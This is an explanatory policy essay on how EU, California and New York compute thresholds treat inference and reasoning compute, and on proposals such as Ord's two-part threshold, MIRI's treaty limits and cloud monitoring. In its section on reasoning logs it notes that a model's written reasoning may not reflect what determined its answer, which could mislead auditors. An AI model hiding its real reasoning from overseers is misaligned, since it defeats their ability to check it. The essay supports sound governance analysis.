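Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. The one on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page explains that the total covers work intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

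| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research whose only benefit is what people learn from it | No |

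The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The rule on private data can decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. In the earlier example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, generating solutions took 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP and training on the best tenth took 2.2 × 10^23. If the same model had already used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, the total would be about 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, and the total falls to 9.7 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Few developers would give competitors valuable data just to stay under the threshold. The guidelines also accept estimates that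 are off by up to 30%, so a provider this close to the threshold could honestly report a total above or below it.

Later training by the same provider counts toward the total, even after release, because the Commission treats everything after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Providers below the threshold therefore have to keep tracking their compute.

Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute of early reasoning models, so an outside company could probably teach an open model to reason at length without becoming the provider of the modified version. The one-third figure is only indicative,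 and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The guidelines don't make clear who would have to notify the Commission if a model passes 10^25 FLOP only after a second company modifies it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the second company has added less than a third of the original training compute, and the first isn't responsible for the change.

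### The state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information when releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and report their assessments of catastrophic risk.

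New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. That version also set a $100 million minimum for the cost of training compute and covered distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The final definition excludes distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's on some points. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million instead of $1 million.

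Neither state law has an equivalent of EU designation. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside both laws, however capable it is. The California law states that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three favour counting training compute rather than inference compute, since nobody knows before training how long users will run a model. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can recommend changes in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

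California's law took effect in January 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) describes. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

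Congress could override all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would block state AI laws for three years. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still fighting federal attempts to displace state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

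### Four cases

Here is how the thresholds treat four ways of making a model more capable:

| Case | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen model gets 100 times the inference | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| The developer retrains only the expert router | Counts, but is tiny | Probably counts, but is tiny |
| The developer uses reinforcement learning to lengthen reasoning | Counts | Counts |
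| The developer uses inference to generate training data | Counts, unless the data is public | Unclear |

All three laws measure the computation used for training, which excludes running a frozen model. The EU guidelines' instruction to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities doesn't cover long runs, because it explains how to calculate training compute and the recital behind it refers to work done before deployment. A customer can therefore run a model 100 times longer without changing its legal total, even if the capability gain is as large as one from a much bigger training run.

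**A router-only update.** Yoon and colleagues retrained one router in Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 2,000 solutions. If each solution had 10,000 tokens, ordinary training on them would take about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, one 25-millionth of the EU threshold. The EU counts this compute because the training updates the weights. The two states count it if the training is fine-tuning or a material modification, which seems likely, though neither law defines those terms. Su and colleagues' rerouting method is harder to classify because it uses a training algorithm but leaves the stored weights unchanged. Both methods use too little compute for their classification to affect whether a model reaches a threshold.

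**Longer reasoning.** The thresholds count reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason for longer, because the state laws name reinforcement learning and the EU guidelines cover any compute that updates the weights. But this training could greatly improve a model while adding little to its total compute. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 makes eight attempts at each of a million problems, with 20,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and training on them takes 3.6 × 10^22, which together is about 1.4% of V3's pre-training compute.

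If another company does the reinforcement learning, the EU's one-third rule applies. The state laws are less clear. They define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used" or intends to use, which suggests that a company making a small change to someone else's model isn't covered. But they also count the original training run toward a modified model's compute, without specifying whether the same company must have done that run.

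The EU counts inference used to generate training data if the data is private. The state laws don't mention synthetic data. A regulator could argue that a model was "trained using" the computation that produced its data, while a developer could argue that only the training run counts. In the earlier example, the regulator's reading gives 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the developer's 2.2 × 10^23.

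Even the EU rule can miss a long series of improvements. Suppose a developer trains five generations of models from scratch, using each one to generate data for the next, and each generation takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The project uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, twice the threshold, but no single model passes the threshold because the compute used to train its predecessors doesn't count. If the developer had kept training the same weights, the total would have passed the threshold in the third round.

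### Tests above the threshold

The EU's rules do take inference into account once a model is in the systemic-risk class. The model's provider can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations. It lists methods such as fine-tuning the model, improving prompts, and adjusting test-time compute, scaffolding and tools. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and must test it under conditions like those of its expected use. Their evaluation teams also need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

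The Code also covers gains that appear after release. A signatory has to update its report to the Commission's AI Office when it has reason to think its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. One listed example is an increase in inference compute that materially changes the model's capabilities. So giving a frozen model 100 times the inference compute doesn't count towards the threshold, but it can require a new risk assessment if the model is already in the systemic-risk class.

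The Code sets no token budget, so its effect depends on what counts as state of the art. After AISI's 2026 results, a provider would struggle to defend a hacking test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens. The requirement to match likely attackers also supports a larger budget, since a run of 100 million tokens can cost under $100. But providers choose their own budgets, and the AI Office has to notice if they are too small.

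California and New York leave these choices to the developer. A large developer has to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and follow that description, but neither state sets standards for elicitation. Developers also have to publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a model, and large developers define that term in their frameworks. Raising a token limit doesn't modify the model in the ordinary sense, so it probably wouldn't require a new report.

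Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the hypothetical sabotage test, a developer that knew of the 30% score but published only the 5% score could well mislead the public. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that never tried the larger budget would be legally safer than one that did.

None of this applies to a model below the thresholds, such as DeepSeek's R1, at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. In the EU, the provider of a free, open-source model below the threshold doesn't have to keep technical documentation of its test results for regulators, unless the Commission designates the model.

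### Training compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that regulators need a way to decide which models to examine. Testing every model thoroughly would be expensive, and the results would arrive only after training. Training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement.

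Training compute is also hard to hide. The EU guidelines estimate it from hardware with the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed they achieve. One of the examples in the guidelines uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 chips about 23 days, and 10^26 takes them nearly eight months. Such a project leaves electricity bills, chip purchases or cloud contracts that an investigator could check. By contrast, a hundred long chains of reasoning on DeepSeek-V3 take the equivalent of about five minutes on one chip.

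The threshold also excludes small companies. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million, close to the $100 million minimum that New York dropped. Keeping that minimum would make little difference at this price, but if computing became ten times cheaper, it would exempt models that the 10^26 threshold still covers.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As training budgets grow, more models pass 10^25 FLOP without being among the most advanced, so their providers have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. Better methods also make other models dangerous with less compute, so they stay below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on a model's characteristics may quickly become outdated and be difficult to update. It instead favors regulating the companies that develop the most powerful models.

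The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. According to Recital 111, people may also understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is released and others use it. These limitations are a strong objection to using compute as the only test, but a weaker one to using it as a first filter. The leading developers' models are probably already well above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's evaluation duties apply to them no matter how long users run them.

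The filter is weakest for efficient open models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Anyone can download one and run it for as long as they can afford, and the developer may never learn the results. In the EU, the Commission could designate such a model, but it would need evidence from tests run with a large enough compute budget, and the law doesn't require the developer to run those tests.

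## Proposals for rules that cover inference

The simplest way to cover inference would be to add the compute used to run a model to the compute used to train it, but the numbers don't work. A model with 37 billion active weights uses about 74 billion FLOP per token, so one of AISI's 50-million-token runs takes

50 million × 74 billion = 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP

Such a run uses less than a millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A model 1% below the threshold would need about 27,000 of these runs to reach it, yet a single run might be enough to complete a dangerous task.

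Adding up everyone's runs causes the opposite problem. If 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the model will use another 10^25 FLOP in about 135 days. It would then cross the threshold because of its popularity, even though it can do no more for any one user than before. In his essay for Forethought, Ord also objects that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use them, which is harder to govern.

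Addition fails because the gain from inference depends on ratios. At Ord's exchange rate of 0.7, using 100 times the usual inference is worth 25 times the training compute, however few FLOP it takes. Written without logarithms, Ord's rule of thumb is a multiplication:

equivalent training compute = training compute × (inference multiple)^0.7

The developer knows the training compute, but the inference multiple depends on what each user is willing to pay. To use this formula, a regulator would have to assume a multiple in advance.

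### Lowering the threshold by a safety margin

Suppose the regulator assumes that users can make good use of 100 times the usual inference. To cover every model that could then perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would have to fall to

10^25 / 100^0.7 = 10^23.6, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP

The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Usable increase in inference | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 0.7 | Rate of 1 |
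|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 100 times | 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 1,000 times | 3.2 × 10^23 | 7.9 × 10^22 | 10^22 |

A lower threshold would cover many more models. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that might have reached that level but probably hadn't. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 above 10^23. A straight line between the counts of 33 and 324 on logarithmic axes gives about 160 models above 4 × 10^23, roughly five times as many as above the current threshold. The true number was probably higher, because small models often go unrecorded.

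The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows every year. Epoch AI's central projection for notable models above 10^26 FLOP, the level used in California and New York, was 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator who chose a fixed threshold with a safety margin would soon have hundreds of models to oversee.

Regulators could verify the lower threshold from chip records and cloud contracts, as they do the current one. But at 50% utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips reach 4 × 10^23 FLOP in about nine days, which costs roughly $450,000 at $2 per chip per hour. The rule would therefore cover universities and small companies, whose projects regulators could more easily miss.

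It would also cover models that gain little from extra inference. Epoch AI estimates that the smallest Llama 3 model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That model's accuracy on word problems rose by less than one percentage point when Brown and colleagues chose each answer from 10,000 attempts instead of 100.

The margin makes more sense for some legal aims than for others. If a law is meant to cover models that can help with a particular attack, it matters that a small model can gain that ability with extra inference. But the EU's systemic-risk class is for models that match the most advanced ones, which also improve with extra inference. A small model with 100 times the inference may match last year's leading model at its ordinary setting and still be far behind this year's leading model given the same increase.

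The EU may instead raise the threshold under political pressure. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Applying the same safety margin to 10^26 would give 4 × 10^24, less than half the current threshold.

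### Ord's two-part threshold

In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests a way to avoid covering so many models that gain little from inference. The rules would apply to every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also to models above a lower limit, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their developers trained them to benefit from large amounts of inference. At Ord's rate, a model at the lower limit would need about 700 times its usual inference to perform like one at the upper limit. Few studies show a single language model making good use of that much inference, so the lower limit is cautious.

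A regulator could check the training records for reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, or run the model with short and long reasoning and see how much its score rises. Lawmakers would still have to specify how large a rise counts. Ord acknowledges that the rule would be more complex and have fewer clear boundaries than a single threshold.

The second condition may no longer exclude many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, noted that practically all other frontier companies had copied o1's approach. If almost every new model above 10^24 FLOP can reason at length, the rule works much like a single threshold at 10^24 FLOP.

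A developer could also release a model without reasoning training and leave another company to add it, which might take only a few per cent of the original compute. The law would then have to specify which company was responsible. Some models would fall outside the rule entirely, because repeated sampling can greatly improve a model that has had no reasoning training, provided a program can check the answers.

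### MIRI's international limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes much stricter limits, because it wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. The limits are:

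| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers must declare it, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limits apply to compute rather than capability because nobody knows what a model can do until after it is trained, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. MIRI set the limits below the training compute of existing frontier models because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Coalition members could change the limits later and make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

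To verify compliance, the coalition would track AI chips and check how they were being used. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) applies the treaty to clusters with at least the capacity of 16 H100 chips. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s running constantly at full speed would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The 10^22 limit is much easier to reach in secret. A cluster of 15 H100s, just below the treaty's threshold, could pass it in about eight days at full speed or 16 days at half speed. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't monitor even 16-chip clusters reliably.

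The treaty restricts inference only indirectly. People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and the FLOP limits would not stop them from giving those models more tokens or better software. MIRI believed the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but such changes could make them so without any further training.

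Developers could also add up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training to existing models. That is about twice the compute in the earlier example of reasoning training on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP in total.

MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect in one to two years, when better methods will have reduced the compute needed for a given capability. It cites a published estimate that this compute falls about threefold a year, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster fall. At the threefold rate, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one trained today with 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If users could also apply 100 times the usual inference at a rate of 0.7, the equivalent would be 7.5 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures are too high if the gains level off early or don't combine fully, and too low if the compute needed is falling faster. MIRI allowed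 for algorithmic progress when it chose the limits, but says the effects of post-training and inference remain uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds should allow for gains from inference, but doesn't say how large the allowance in MIRI's limits should be.

### Declared budgets, tests and reasoning logs

Caparelli Piochi would regulate inference directly, by adding three requirements to the EU's Code of Practice. None of them would need a research breakthrough.

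**Declared budgets.** Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one model call. Auditors would check the declaration against signed technical specifications and usage logs. Much of the data already exists. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon count tokens for each request and record reasoning tokens separately.

A limit per call does little to limit an agent's total compute, though, because an agent makes hundreds of calls. At 100,000 tokens per call, 500 calls use 50 million tokens. A useful declaration would also need to cover the longest agent run, the number of runs a customer can start at once, and any extra loops inside the model. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents make the problem worse, but overstates it by suggesting that the inference for a single agent task can exceed the model's training compute.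 A 50-million-token run of DeepSeek-V3 uses about 1/900,000 of the compute used to train it.

The provider also writes the logs that the auditors check. Secure hardware could certify which model ran and how, but Ansari estimates that AI companies are two to three years from offering this for ordinary requests. Mathematical proofs that a provider ran the stated model may be five to ten years away.

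**Tests at the highest budget.** Providers would have to run dangerous-capability tests at the largest compute budget they offer. The current Code requires them to use state-of-the-art elicitation but lets them choose the budget. Outside testers such as AISI could check the results by repeating some of the runs. If costs rise in proportion to tokens, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks would cost about $71,000 with 1 billion tokens per run. A large developer could easily pay that, but a university might not be able to.

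Testers have to try budgets below the highest one, since some models do worse when they reason for longer. They also have to try different ways of using the same budget. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) compares a single chain of reasoning with a search that tries b options at each step. If the model rarely gets a step right and the task needs m steps, the search is about b^(m/2) times as likely to succeed for the same compute, or 64 times with four options and six steps. If the model nearly always gets each step right, the single chain is better.

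Repeated attempts may have no maximum budget to test, because customers can buy as many as they can afford. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical standard, based on what someone with given resources could get from the model in a given time. AISI paid $85 for 100 million tokens, and at that price an attacker with $10,000 could buy nearly 12 billion. A law could define several attackers with different resources and time limits, and require a test for each. The results would still depend on the testers' skill, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate everything users will find.

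**Reasoning logs.** For high-risk uses, providers would keep the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors on request. The text is easy to store but slow to read, since a million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. Auditors would probably need another model to pick out the parts worth checking.

The logs could also mislead auditors. Caparelli Piochi warns that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer, and proposes requiring developers to disclose hidden reasoning and any training methods that make written reasoning less faithful. Auditors would then know that a looped model does some of its computation without text, but not what that computation was.

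Privacy is another obstacle. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but some approved customers can opt to have none kept. A law would have to override such agreements for high-risk uses or exempt the customers who have them.

### Regulating companies or capabilities

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as whole companies, as American law already does with banks and insurers. The rules might apply to companies above a certain level of annual spending on AI research or compute, which regulators could check in audited accounts. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan expected only five to ten American firms to be at the frontier.

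A company above the trigger would stay covered whatever mix of training and inference it used. Regulators would also avoid some questions about what counts as training compute, such as whether to include failed runs or whether a model that keeps learning in use is still in training. The company's duties could cover internal models and any decision to raise a token limit. Goemans and colleagues suggest an extra review before a company offers extended reasoning.

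The main gap is that a company can build a capable model on a small budget. At $2 per chip-hour, the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP behind DeepSeek's R1 would cost about $4 million, so a trigger of, say, $1 billion a year would not cover a company that spent little on anything else. A broad definition of compute spending could also cover cloud companies that only run other firms' models. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, add that licensing could protect established companies from competition and that compliance could become a formality.

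A law could instead set a capability threshold, such as the ability to complete a certain kind of cyberattack. That would target the danger most directly, and government testers could measure the capability. But the law would also have to fix the token budget, because the same model can score above or below the threshold depending on that budget, as in the imaginary sabotage test. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

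*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute thresholds as a first filter that complements capability thresholds. Under that arrangement, developers could be required to run a modest set of tests, at several inference budgets, on every model above a low compute threshold. The results would determine which models face heavier duties. This would make it easier to regulate the roughly 160 models above 4 × 10^23 FLOP, because most would need only the tests.

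### Monitoring through cloud providers

Cloud companies can see large amounts of inference as it happens. Goemans and colleagues discuss having these companies verify customers' identities, scan selected activity for signs of misuse, and look for unusual patterns of compute use. Goemans and colleagues think combining these measures is most promising. If a scan flagged possible misuse and the customer's compute use also jumped, the company could inspect specific logs, unless the activity fitted a verified customer's legitimate work.

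Compute use alone is a weak signal. An $85 run of 100 million tokens would not stand out among business customers running agents all day. An attacker could also split the work among several accounts. If a provider limited each account to 10 million tokens a day, ten accounts could use 100 million tokens in one day instead of the ten days one account would need.

The reliability of enforcement technology is a bigger obstacle than its availability. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen of them, including usage records and rate limits, already had commercial technology in use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. Rules that depend on a provider's cooperation can restrain its customers but do little if the provider itself evades them.

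### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't cap its token budget after release or log what users do with it. Caparelli Piochi therefore asks only for disclosure in the model card, the document that describes a released model. The card could show how scores change with the budget. This would help defenders prepare, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using a larger budget. Someone who runs the model on their own chips also avoids monitoring by a cloud provider.

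Ord argues that a shift to inference makes open models less dangerous, because users have to pay for the compute themselves. That cost matters for someone who wants to run a model at the scale of ChatGPT, but much less for an attacker with a single target. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, though that model made less progress than the leading ones. Open models can also narrow the gap with closed models by using more tokens. Goemans and colleagues cite results from DeepSeek in which its V3.2 model beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

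Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, and the tests need to allow for budgets that users can't yet afford. If the cost of running the same weights halves every year, the money that buys 100 million tokens today will buy 400 million in two years. On a task where each doubling of the token budget adds four percentage points to the success rate, that is a gain of eight points. The developer can't withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded. Testers would also have to fine-tune the model, since users can.

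The case for a lower training threshold is strongest for open-weight models, because the other controls on inference mostly stop working once the weights are public. A law could keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP for closed models and require tests of open models from 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That would place more of the testing burden on universities and small companies, and it would reverse the EU's current approach, which exempts free open-source models below the threshold from some documentation duties. Limiting the extra duty to a few tests at large inference budgets would reduce that burden, and the developer would have the results while it could still decide not to release the model.
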